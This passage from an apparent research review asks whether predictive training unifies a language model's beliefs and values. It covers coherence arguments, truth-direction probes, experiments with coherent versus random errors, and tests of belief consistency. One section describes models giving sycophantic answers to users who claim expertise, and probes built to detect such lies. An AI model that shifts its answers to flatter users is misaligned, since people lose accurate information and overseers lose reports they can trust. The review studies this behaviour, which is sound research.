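Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objects from the other direction, that the theorems are too easy to satisfy. For any agent, let h be everything that has happened to it so far, and define a utility function U(h, a) that is 1 if a is the action the agent would take after h, and 0 otherwise. Every agent, even a creature that just twitches on the ground, always gets the highest possible utility under its own such function. Shah concludes that we can't tell from the fact that a system maximises expected utility whether it pursues goals in the ordinary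 sense, such as gathering resources or resisting interference. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, one of many replies, accepts the argument as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

A money pump shows that an agent's preferences are incoherent only if we restrict what the agent can care about. Grace gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. They have paid to end up where they started, but they wanted a trip to Paris.

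*A simple toy coherence theorem* assumes an agent that cares only about the state of the world at the end of a series of steps. Under that restriction, coherence rules out some policies. If the agent could also receive arbitrary rewards at earlier steps, any policy would be optimal for some set of rewards, because the reward for whatever the policy does at each step could be made large enough to outweigh everything later.

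Log loss is a series of such step-by-step scores, one for each token. The training text already exists, so the network has no final state to bring about. A predictor can be coherent about its own outputs, as the blog commenter pointed out, but that is compatible with its having any preferences about the world or none. Reinforcement learning that scores a long task by its final result is much closer to the case in which the theorem is nontrivial.

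### Whether a force towards coherence acts during prediction

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, but thinks Shah's argument misses how coherence arguments might matter. They could make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling any out. She also argues that behaviour has to fit the preferences the agent actually has, not just look coherent from outside.

In one of her examples, an assistant program agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 for less access than the original $5 membership offered. Perhaps the program just enjoys agreeing to things. But if it wants the user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs the two inconsistently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change.

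Grace expects changes of this kind to leave an agent much as it was, but less conflicted. If it was willing to trade anything between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one, it will probably settle on something like twelve. It probably won't develop an unrelated desire, such as to ride a dolphin, or a desire to make exactly the trades it happened to make before. It will also waste less effort, as a company does when it stops rotating between three chief executives with different plans. So she thinks becoming more coherent usually means pursuing goals more effectively.

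She doesn't claim to know how strong the force is. Humans still fall for the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years, and she isn't sure that a truly incoherent agent should want to reform by its own standards. She also notes that the arguments may not apply to something without preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that the preferences must be ones the agent's own choices could thwart.

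Grace describes three ways the force could act. An agent might notice and fix its own inconsistencies, the people or processes that create it might remove them, or it might lose out to more coherent competitors.

Predictive training offers little scope for self-reform, because the network doesn't make trades and never sees a bill for its inconsistencies.

Competition between models also does little to make their preferences coherent. Developers may keep one network and discard another, but if they compare base models by log loss, they will keep the better predictor. An agent whose incoherent preferences lead it to waste money can fall behind only after somebody has given it money to spend.

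The remaining route looks more promising, since training is powerful at removing faults. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, argues that programmers can make an AI more coherent without targeting incoherence itself, by fixing enough specific problems, such as the AI spending money on taxi rides in a circle. But they can fix only the problems that show up as losses, and in predictive training a preference shows up as a loss only if it leads to a bad prediction.

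Log loss rewards a model for reproducing people's mistakes, so in some cases it favors inconsistent preferences. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 80% of people choose the certain $1 million in the Allais paradox, and 80% choose the small chance of $5 million over the slightly larger chance of $1 million. A model that matches these answers has an average loss of 0.72 bits on each question. A model with consistent preferences might give the certain $1 million a probability of 80%, and therefore also give 80% to the slightly larger chance of $1 million. Its average loss on the second question would be 1.92 bits.

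The pressure to be consistent can still affect a predictor through the people it learns from. People notice and resolve some of the conflicts among their own preferences, and those who repeatedly suffer from the same mistake tend to stop making it. The characters a model learns to imitate should therefore be about as consistent as the people who wrote the text. A landlord and a tenant who have each learned not to waste money will both write like people with fairly stable preferences, but learning to avoid losses gave neither a reason to agree with the other about the rent.

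## Whether training on contradictory text favours the truth

If prediction unifies a model's beliefs, training should favour the right answer when people contradict each other about a fact. An ideal predictor would reproduce the disagreement, but real networks are not ideal and may learn true answers more easily than false ones. Researchers have tested this by training small networks on text in which they control who is wrong, how often, and whether the errors follow a pattern.

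### Truthful and untruthful authors

Nobody labels training text as true or false, yet by 2023 several groups had found that they could read the truth of a statement from a language model's activations. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggested that models learn to recognise truthful authors. Authors who are usually right may also share other traits, such as a formal style. A network that groups them into one truthful persona can guess that someone who is right about vaccines will also be right about the climate.

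Some of their evidence came from Alpaca, an early assistant. They asked it questions from TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, and trained a probe to predict from the question alone whether Alpaca's answer would be true. The probe did slightly better than guessing. They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions. On the remaining questions, which were about unrelated facts, the share of answers that human judges rated true rose from 32% to 58%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 7%. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, the true answers made little or no difference, but the false ones lowered the score from 54% to 31%. A few hundred answers can therefore change how truthful a model is about other subjects. But Alpaca had already been through post-training, which may have taught it to treat truthfulness as a single trait.

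Joshi and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on equations by invented authors. Each of four operators had two meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers randomly chose one to call true. In one version of the text, authors A and B mostly used the true meanings of all four operators, while C mostly used the false ones. Other authors used only three of the operators. For one who had mostly used the true meanings of those three, the network predicted the true meaning of the fourth. In another version, A, B and C were each right about only two operators, with little overlap. The network then predicted that the same author would use the false meaning of the fourth operator, because the most similar author who had used that operator was wrong about it.

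The researchers could also recover both the true and the false answer from the network's activations, whoever the author was. The network seems to have computed both answers and then output the one that matched the author. This looks more like two competing sets of beliefs than a single world model with a list of exceptions.

Because the researchers assigned the label "true" at random, swapping the labels would not have changed the text or the network. The network had learned that authors fall into two groups, but nothing in the equations showed which group was right. It would have learned the same thing if the operators had stood for moral questions. Joshi and colleagues made both meanings of each operator about equally easy to compute and left open whether true answers are simpler to model in real text.

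### One bit for truth

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) calculated how much a network gains by distinguishing true statements from false ones, without modelling who wrote them. They assume that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the earth is flat.

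In their artificial text, each example contains two statements, such as "The capital of France: Paris. Churchill's nationality: British." In a share ρ of the examples, both answers are correct. In the rest, both are random. A network that has memorised the facts can check the first answer to work out which kind of example it is reading. This takes one bit of information, "true" or "false".

Suppose 80% of the examples are true and there are 1,024 possible answers. A network that ignores the bit gives the correct second answer a probability of about 80% and spreads the other 20% over the rest. A network that uses the bit gives the correct answer a probability of 100% in true examples and spreads its probability evenly in false ones.

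| | Share of examples | Loss without the bit | Loss with the bit | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True examples | 80% | 0.32 bits | 0 bits | 0.32 bits |
| False examples | 20% | 12.32 bits | 10 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Average | | 2.72 bits | 2 bits | 0.72 bits |

When there are many possible answers, the average saving approaches the binary entropy of ρ:

H(ρ) = ρ log₂(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂(1/(1 − ρ))

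The saving is largest, at one bit, when half the examples are true. When 99% are true, it is only 0.08 bits, because there are few falsehoods to detect.

In the table, nearly two thirds of the average saving comes from the false examples. The network tracks truth partly because this helps it predict falsehoods, and after a false statement it lowers the probability of an answer it represents as correct. So the network distinguishes true from false without tending to say what is true.

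Ravfogel and colleagues also treat the answer that appears most often for a given subject as the true one. If most of the training text gave Sydney as Australia's capital, a network of this kind would mark Sydney as true.

To check whether falsehoods cluster, they used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the events they counted were marked as definitely not having happened. If these were scattered at random, both events in a pair from the same article would have this label about 0.04% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09%. However, *MAVEN-Fact* (2024), which describes the collection, uses the label for the "definite non-occurrence" of an event, not for a false claim. An accurate report that a bridge did not collapse and nobody died would contain two such events. The result therefore shows that events reported as not having happened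 cluster together, which is weak evidence about whether errors and lies do.

### How matching facts cancel

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how a very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, computes the bit. When the network reads "The capital of France", it adds the answer it has memorised, Paris, to its running representation of the text and subtracts the subject, France. When it reads an answer, it subtracts that answer and adds the subject the answer belongs to. If the answer in the text is Paris, all the terms cancel. If it is Rome, four terms remain: plus Paris, minus Rome, minus France and plus Italy.

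The network then rescales the representation to a fixed length, a standard step called normalisation. Suppose the representation also contains a signal of size 1 for the next answer, "British". If the first statement was true, only this signal remains, and rescaling leaves it at 1. If the statement was false, the four leftovers (each also of size 1, say) bring the total length to √5, so rescaling shrinks the signal to 1/√5, or about 0.45. A larger signal makes the network more confident, so it predicts the next answer more confidently after a true statement than after a false one. After a false statement, the leftover signal for "Paris" also competes with the equally large signal for "British".

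This difference in scale produces a truth direction, a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. The researchers proved that, without normalisation, their simplest model has no such direction at the first answer.

Networks in which every part was trained learned the facts first and developed a truth direction later. With 99% true examples, a network memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches of training. It then gave the memorised answer a probability of nearly 100%, even after a false statement. The truth direction appeared suddenly after about 7,500 batches, and the network became less confident after false statements at roughly the same time. This order makes sense, since a network can't classify "Rome" as wrong until it has learned that the right answer is "Paris". The truth direction appeared later when false statements were rarer, and it never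 appeared in these networks when all the text was true.

Larger models show some of the same behaviour. Llama 3 8B assigned the correct answer about 4.5 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. When the researchers pushed its activations along the truth direction, the probability of the correct answer tended to rise, even after false sentences. They also tested versions of the base model Pythia-6.9B saved at different points in training. After 1,000 steps, the model had learned almost none of the test facts, and a probe couldn't distinguish true preceding sentences from false ones. By the end, it completed 88% of the facts, and the probe ranked a true context above a false one 83% of the time. But the two abilities grew together for much of training, and the researchers found no evidence that normalisation created the separation. They present their mechanism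 as one way a truth direction could form, probably not the only one.

Progress in large base models may not be steady either. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested saved versions of the open model OLMo3. Their prompts gave correctly labelled examples of obvious claims, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan (false), then asked about common misconceptions and about claims that sound false but are true, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. Scores on these questions jumped up and down during training, while scores on ordinary tests stayed stable. Wen and colleagues think that better and shallower ways of answering compete for the network's limited capacity. But a model could also have a good representation of truth throughout and only sometimes use it for this task, so the result doesn't show that the representation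 itself comes and goes.

### Random errors and coherent false rules

In the artificial text of Ravfogel and colleagues, the errors follow no common pattern. With 512 possible answers, the correct one would be more than 50 times as common as any other even if only 10% of the examples were true. If all the false examples instead followed one alternative set of facts, the bit would reduce loss by just as much, but it would only identify which of two groups had written the text. Amodei's "web of truth" argument has the same limitation, because it works best when people make different mistakes.

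Konstantin Krestnikov's *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* compares the two kinds of error directly. Krestnikov generated 5,000 arithmetic and algebra problems and included each one twice, with a correct step-by-step solution and with one containing a mistake. In one version of the training text, the mistakes were random. In another, every mistake for a given type of problem came from one coherent false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

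The expression 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. With random errors, the answer might be 2x + 11 here and wrong in some other way on the next problem. The false rule always gives 2x + 5, and someone who knew the rule could predict its answer to every similar problem.

Krestnikov then trained networks with between 3.5 million and 86 million parameters from scratch. To see which solutions they favoured, he listed every wrong solution that his error generator could have produced for a problem and calculated

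share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ)]

Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a false one, so a network that reproduced these frequencies would have a share of exactly 50%, however many false solutions were possible. He also reported pair accuracy, which most earlier work used. This is the percentage of problems for which the network assigns a higher probability per token to the correct solution than to one particular false solution.

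| Parameters | Share, random errors | Pair accuracy, random errors | Share, coherent false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 49.3% |

(The last column includes only problems whose true and false solutions are equally long, because shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities.)

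At 86 million parameters, correct solutions had a modest advantage over random errors and none over a coherent false rule. Problems from a different generator gave almost the same result at that size (59.4% against random errors and 50% against a coherent false rule). On these problems, the advantage over random errors already appeared at 12 million parameters.

Small networks give some probability to solutions that never occurred in training. Adding up the probabilities of many false solutions counts much of this probability against the correct one, so the very low shares for the smallest networks don't mean that they had a bias towards errors. In a related test, a network with 3.5 million parameters that was trained without any errors still had a share of only 64%.

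Krestnikov acknowledges he can't rule out that the 59% has its own bias. For example, a network that imitates unpredictable mistakes might invent some that the generator could never make. These wouldn't be on the list, so the correct solution's share would look too large.

Krestnikov also replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs. When each name always had the same replacement, such as "Japan" for "France" and "Tokyo" for "Paris", networks trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs preferred the original in 46% to 49% of pairs. The altered text is wrong throughout, but it is about as internally consistent as the original.

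### Why pair accuracy exaggerated the effect

Networks of every size appear to strongly prefer the truth to random errors when measured by pair accuracy, in large part because the probability of being wrong is divided among many possible errors. If a network gives the correct solution 50% and spreads the other 50% evenly over ten possible mistakes, each mistake gets only 5%. The correct solution then wins every comparison, even though the network assigns equal total probability to being right and being wrong. With a single false rule, the full 50% goes to one false solution, so pair accuracy compares the total probability of being right with that of being wrong.

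This problem undermined the first version of Krestnikov's own paper. He had argued that networks favour the truth because it is easier to compress, and that they should favour a false system less the more information it takes to describe. His main evidence came from networks trained on several competing false rules, with one picked at random for each problem. Going from one false rule to two raised pair accuracy from 47% to 79%. But when he added up the probabilities of all the false solutions, the correct solution's share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%.

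In another test he used a single false rule but varied how many numbers a network would have to memorise to apply it. As the rule grew from one number to 64, the correct solution's share against the false solution in the text rose from 56% to 72% in networks with 86 million parameters. Its share didn't rise against all the solutions the rule might have given, because networks that hadn't learned the longer rules were spreading their guesses among those solutions.

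In the revised version, Krestnikov withdraws the claim that the preference for truth depends on the length of the false system's description. He also withdraws the claims that networks of every size prefer the truth to random errors and that they prefer coherent errors to the truth. The apparent preference for coherent errors arose because the false solutions in that condition were slightly shorter.

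The simplest version of the memorising test also produced an exception, a consistent error that did less well than the truth. With only one number to memorise, the false rule adds the same amount to the first product in every problem and then carries on correctly. Yet the correct solution had a share of 56% at 86 million parameters and 63% at 3.5 million. Each problem has only one false solution and the lengths match, so neither of the usual distortions applies. Krestnikov has no explanation. It may matter that a network has to do the multiplication correctly before it can apply this rule, whereas a(b + c) = ab + c replaces the correct method with another that is just as short.

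### Errors with a pattern

In a further experiment, Krestnikov kept the same list of possible false answers and changed only how one was chosen for each problem in the training text. In some texts the choice was random. In others it depended on the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem, so that a number ending in 3 always led to one kind of mistake and a number ending in 4 to another. A network can learn this pattern, though patterns based on two or three digits, which he also tried, are harder to learn. He tested networks with between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters on new problems.

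When the errors were random, the share of correct answers was 55% to 57%. When the errors depended on one digit, it fell to between 43% and 45%. With the harder patterns, which he tested at two sizes, it was 48% or 49%. When the errors followed a perfectly regular rule that depended on all the numbers at once, which the networks never learned, the share was 53% to 56%, much as it was with random errors. So a pattern that the network can't learn has about the same effect as random errors.

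A network can give the correct answer a share below 50% without having adopted the false system. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had 65% when Krestnikov compared it only with the false answer that the pattern picked. The network had partly learned the pattern and gave some probability to other mistakes on the list. It might also have given the correct answer less probability, but he had deleted the networks before he could separate these explanations. A simple coherent rule, which should be at least as easy to learn, gave about 50%, but it has only one false answer per problem, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

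Frequency also affects which solution a network prefers. When a coherent false rule produced 60% of the solutions, the smallest networks preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, rising to 90% of pairs when the rule produced 80% of the solutions. If the errors are random, networks can favour the correct solution by more than its frequency would predict. When each problem had four different errors for every correct solution, the correct one made up 20% of the solutions, but the largest of the original networks gave it a share of 36%.

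The kind of error in the training text also affects what a network writes. Networks of that size solved 53% of test problems after training on random errors and 36% after training on a coherent false rule. Part of this gap arises because random errors split their probability among many wrong answers. A network that writes its most probable answer can therefore be right even if it gives the correct answer a small probability, as long as it gives each wrong answer less.

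These networks are small by current standards. The largest completed less than one pass through their training text, and Krestnikov ran each condition at those sizes only once or twice. An older design with 413 million parameters showed hardly any advantage for the truth over random errors, so the effect may depend on the architecture. Nearly all the controlled measurements come from artificial mathematics, and he makes no claims about commercial models.

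### What prediction selects for

The results fit the idea that predictive training favours regularities that a network can learn. True statements are often more regular than false ones, as Amodei argued about arithmetic, but organised falsehoods can be just as regular. When followers of a conspiracy theory all give the same account, their statements are easier to predict than the same number of unrelated mistakes, and training does less to make a network discount them.

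However, nobody in Krestnikov's text suffers for using the false rule, whereas the woman with the wrong bus time missed her bus. When he added checks that linked the false solutions to other calculations, pair accuracy rose from 47% to 71% in the smallest networks and from 51% to 61% in the largest. We would expect a rise if networks favour errors less when those errors conflict with other facts. But he didn't measure the share for this condition, and pair accuracy had already misled him elsewhere, so he doesn't interpret how the effect changed with size. The experiment would be worth repeating with the better measure, because it comes closest to testing the argument about missed buses.

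### A matching experiment on values

To run the same kind of test on values, researchers would have to control the preferences in the training text. *Utility Engineering* (2025) measured how consistent the preferences of 23 existing models were, but this doesn't show how a known mixture of preferences in the text would affect a network.

A simple version could use choices between flats. Half the authors would prefer a quiet flat to a large one and a large one to a sunny one, and the other half would rank them in reverse. Every choice would appear twice, once from each group, so a network that matched the frequencies would give each option 50%. In another version, the second group would choose by tossing a coin. The coin would agree with the first group's ranking half the time, so a network that matched the frequencies would give that ranking's choice 75%. Because each choice has only two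 options, the ranking couldn't gain an advantage from the remaining probability being split among several alternatives.

If values behave like Krestnikov's rules, a model might favour a consistent ranking over coin tosses slightly more than its baseline, but it would favour neither of two opposite rankings. A cue in the text, such as the author's job, should then make the model follow one ranking or the other, as the authors' names did in the equations of Joshi and colleagues. This result alone wouldn't show that values differ from beliefs, because models also didn't favour true beliefs over coherent false ones.

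The text would also have to include consequences. Suppose the two groups disagree about both whether a flat is damp and what makes a flat good. Later passages report that mould grew on the walls whichever group the tenant belonged to, and that people who like quiet were happy on the quiet street while the others were bored there. The mould is evidence against one group's belief, but the happiness and boredom are what we would expect from each group's ranking.

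If prediction unifies beliefs but not values, the network should predict mould for every tenant in a damp flat, while still predicting different choices for the two groups. If beliefs stay divided, it should predict mould mainly when the tenant believes the flat is damp. If values also become unified, the network should start to predict one ranking more often than the other when nothing in the text identifies the author, even though both are equally common. To test this last prediction, researchers would need to train many networks and check that each one favoured the same ranking, because a single network could come to favour either by chance.

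## Whether models hold one consistent picture of the world

Krestnikov's networks were small and learned mostly arithmetic, from text that showed no consequences of being wrong. A model trained on the internet has more evidence to learn from, because people who are wrong about bus times also write about missing buses. Researchers look for a unified picture of the world in such models in two ways. Some search the activations for a single signal that distinguishes true statements from false ones on every subject. Others check whether a model's answers, forecasts and bets are consistent with each other. The two methods can give different results. In the taxi networks, a probe could read the taxi's location, but the routes the networks produced implied an impossible map.

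### A mark of truth inside the network

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that language models have a truth direction. They used plain sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) says Marks and Tegmark found that the direction carried over to other topics and sentence structures. We would expect this if a model marked truth the same way whatever the subject.

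Researchers usually score a probe by how often it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 100% is perfect and 50% is no better than guessing. A score of 0% means the probe separates the two perfectly but ranks every false statement above every true one.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested whether the direction comes from the model's training. They trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. All four scored 100% on the base model Llama 3.1 8B, but between 50% and 58% on a copy of the network with random parameters, so the probes weren't creating the pattern themselves.

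A probe could still do well on such statements by detecting familiarity, since "Paris" appears with "France" far more often than with "Australia". Negated statements separate truth from familiarity, because "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true even though the two names rarely appear together.

Poulis and colleagues trained probes at each of the 32 layers, or successive processing stages, of the assistant Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on positive statements classified these almost perfectly. But between layers 4 and 10, they scored close to 0% on negated statements, so they marked "Paris is not in Australia" as false. By the middle layers, they classified both kinds correctly. The network seems to first represent whether the city and the country belong together, and to process the "not" later. Earlier studies often examined only one layer, which may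 explain some of their disagreements about negation.

Bao and colleagues found that whether probes work on negated statements also depends on the model. They trained probes on positive statements about six subjects, such as inventors and chemical symbols, and counted the subjects for which the probes did better than chance on the negated versions.

| Model | Base version | Assistant version |
|---|---|---|
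| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The base versions improved almost as much as the assistants, so most of the improvement probably comes from predictive training, though doing better than chance is not a demanding test.

Probes do worse on harder statements. In Poulis and colleagues' tests, some statements listed five cities and said how many were in Germany. A probe trained on a two-city version scored only 57% on these, although a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 82%. Probes also worked well on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, but got worse with each added operation. These results are only weak evidence that a model's beliefs are divided. Someone who glances at (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 without working it out has no opinion about whether it is true, and a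 network given the equation may not have computed the answer either.

The direction also changes with the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the best direction for separating true from false in the early and middle layers was almost at right angles to the best direction without the question. Yet the question also made the directions more general. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic scored 96% on simple facts about cities when the question was included, but the same kind of probe transferred poorly without it. The network may compute a general signal of truth mainly when the context calls for one. All four models they tested were assistants, so post-training may have taught them to do this.

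### One direction or several

Two papers from 2025 cast doubt on the idea that a model represents truth the same way in every subject. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven sets of questions, including trivia, biology and school mathematics. Most of the probes did much worse on subjects they weren't trained on. The cosine between the directions the probes learned, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was below 0.5 for most pairs and above 0.7 for two similar sets of general-knowledge questions. Training a probe on six of the sets didn't make it reliable on the seventh.

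"Orthogonal" is a strong word for these results. Two random directions in the 3,584-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero (1/√3584), so a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 would be a considerable overlap.

The study is also hard to use as evidence about beliefs, because the probes had to predict whether the model's own answer was right. Suppose a model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It will answer "Sydney", and any internal representation of what it takes to be true will mark that answer as true. To predict that the answer is wrong, a probe has to find signs of guesswork or confusion, and these may well differ between biology and arithmetic. So a model with a single picture of the world could still produce these results.

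Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested something closer to belief. They changed the presentation of true and false statements without changing the facts. They added typos and stray punctuation, translated statements into French or Spanish, and rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They then trained new probes on the altered statements, so a low score means that true and false are harder to tell apart in the activations, not just that an old probe no longer fits.

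Probes of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored at least 96% on the original statements in the simplest dataset. In every family of models tested, scores fell as the wording became less like ordinary text. Translation lowered scores a lot, even though the translated text was not especially unusual. Negation did not lower them once the researchers retrained the probe. If a model can separate truth from falsehood about a city in English but does so less well in French, its knowledge is partly tied to particular wording. Some of the drop may come from bad translations or from typos that make a statement hard to read.

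Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both sides are partly right. They think that a model has some directions that mark truth across many subjects, some that work for only one, and others in between. They collected five types of truth:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as "Water boils at 100°C at sea level"
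- logical, such as the rule that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C
- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical, such as "I told the jury the correct information"

In the assistant model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a probe trained on any one type of statement worked well on the other four, which is good evidence that all five types share a direction. This direction seems to indicate that a statement fits whatever facts are relevant to it. It doesn't indicate that the things described exist, because it also works for fictional statements, and a claim about Frodo can be correct only relative to a story.

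The probes failed on two datasets about lying. To build one of them, the researchers asked the model science questions, then asked them again with a note from a user who claimed expertise, such as a mathematics PhD, and favoured a particular answer. If the model changed its answer to agree with the user, they counted the new answer as a sycophantic lie. Probes trained on the five types scored only about 55% at detecting these lies. But a mathematician's opinion is evidence about mathematics, so in some of these cases the model may have changed its belief as well as its answer, which would mean it wasn't lying.

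In the other dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, and the researchers counted true statements as lies because they broke the instruction. A probe that tracked literal truth would therefore score close to 0%, and one that tracked what the character was supposed to say would score close to 100%. The probes again scored only a little above 50%, so under this instruction they followed neither literal truth nor the role. This result fits poorly with both the view that the mark stays on the same facts whatever the persona and the view that each persona has its own mark. However, the newer probe in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* does separate true from false statements during role-play, so the low scores may come from how Ying and colleagues trained their probes.

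When they trained one probe on all the datasets together, it did well on each one. They conclude that a general direction exists even though training on a single dataset often fails to find it. But a joint probe can succeed without a shared mark. Suppose a network stores the truth of geographical statements in one number, of arithmetical statements in a second, and of statements about fiction in a third. Each number is +1 for true, −1 for false, and 0 when the statement is about something else. A probe that adds the three numbers will always be right, although the network has three separate marks. A probe trained only on geography would do no better than guessing on fiction. The good transfer between the five types of truth is therefore stronger evidence of a shared mark than the joint probe's success.

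The joint probe also has to sort the dishonest character's true statements in with the lies, so whatever it tracks can't be literal truth.

Ying and colleagues also explain why other researchers found nearly unrelated directions. They replaced the ordinary cosine between two probe directions a and b with

cos(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data, which records how the dimensions vary together. This is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same statements. It ignores differences in dimensions where the activations hardly vary, and in their data fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions mattered much. The new measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes carried over from one dataset to another, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Two probes that give correlated scores will sort statements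 in much the same way, so a close relationship is to be expected. But it does show that a low ordinary cosine is poor evidence that a model has separate marks of truth.

To find the more specialised directions, the researchers removed the general ones from the activations and trained probes on what was left. Each new probe did well on its own subject but little better than guessing on others. So the model also carries information about truth that is specific to each subject.

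A direction can contain information about truth without affecting what the model writes. Ying and colleagues tested for such an effect by pushing the activations of a smaller Llama model along different directions while it answered 1,024 factual questions. They measured the log of the ratio of the right answer's probability to a wrong answer's. On average, the specialised directions raised this number by 0.05 and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If these are natural logarithms, the odds of the right answer rose by about 5% with the specialised directions and fell by about 7% with the general one. Both effects are small, but a shared picture of the world should help a model answer questions, and the general direction slightly lowered the odds of a right answer.

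The researchers suggest that the general direction mixes information about facts and sycophancy, because pushing along the sycophancy direction did even more harm. They also suggest that the general direction may be just a sum of specialised directions, as in the example of the three numbers, and that only the specialised ones affect the output. Ravfogel and colleagues had more success when they pushed a Llama model along a truth direction learned from factual sentences, which fits the idea that narrower directions affect the output more.

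### What the ethical statements show

Probes trained on facts carried over to the ethical statements, and vice versa. But the ethical statements describe conduct that people generally approve of or condemn, and leave out cases where values conflict, such as whether a landlord should raise the rent. The result therefore may not show that prediction unifies values in the same way as beliefs.

A network can also represent what people approve of without sharing their approval. A probe that separates telling a jury the truth from lying to it may be detecting what most readers would accept, and that feature would also separate "Water boils at 100°C" from a false alternative. The approved act in this example is also honest, so some of the overlap may have nothing to do with ethics in general.

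The ethical statements overlapped only partly with the four other types of truth. After removing the directions shared by all their datasets, Ying and colleagues extracted further directions that the other four types shared but the ethical statements did not. To learn about values, researchers would have to use statements on which the personas disagree. If a probe trained on facts classified "The rent should go up" as true in a landlord's letter and false in a tenant's, its output would depend on each persona's values. The same classification in both letters would be some evidence of a single standard, but not that the model prefers anything.

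### Whether answers and actions fit together

The best behavioural tests of pure prediction are still those of Vafa and colleagues. As well as the taxi networks, they tested two networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, one on championship games and one on randomly generated games. Both nearly always predicted legal moves, but only the one trained on random games treated different sequences of moves as equivalent when they led to the same position. Expert players avoid bad moves, so their games show less of what the rules allow. The best of the taxi networks had also learned from random routes. This suggests that a network's picture of the world depends on how much of the world its training data covers, as well as on how well it predicts.

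Most of the evidence on language models comes from assistants. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven of them, including Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, revise their beliefs consistently. They gave each model some of a patient's measurements and recorded its probability that the patient had diabetes, then supplied the remaining measurements and recorded the probability again. They also asked how likely the new measurements were if the patient had diabetes and if the patient did not.

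These answers have to be consistent with each other. In an invented example, a model first gives a 40% chance of diabetes, then estimates that the new measurements are three times as likely in someone who has it as in someone who doesn't. The odds should then rise from 40:60 to 120:60, which is a probability of 67%. If the model gives 90% instead, its answers are inconsistent, whether or not the patient has diabetes.

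Llama 3.1 8B came closest to consistency, with a typical gap (the square root of the average squared difference) of about 24 percentage points. The other models' gaps ranged from about 33 points to 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In every model except GPT-4o, the second probability was a worse guide to the diagnosis than the first, even though the model had more information. The probability calculated from the model's separate answers was better than the one it gave directly. So the separate answers contained relevant information that these models didn't combine well.

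Part of the inconsistency may come from the measurement. Pal and colleagues read the probabilities from a single-letter answer, T or F, and acknowledge that poor techniques for extracting confidence could explain some of their results. *Beyond Calibration* also found that a chat model was much less consistent when its probabilities were taken from its first token than when it wrote them out.

Pal and colleagues then tested whether the models act on their beliefs. They asked the models for probabilities on 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, showed them a market price for each, and asked them to bet. A model that thinks an event is 70% likely should bet on it if the market price implies 45%. No model bet in the direction of its stated belief more than 79% of the time in any version of the test, and the GPT models bet against it more often than not.

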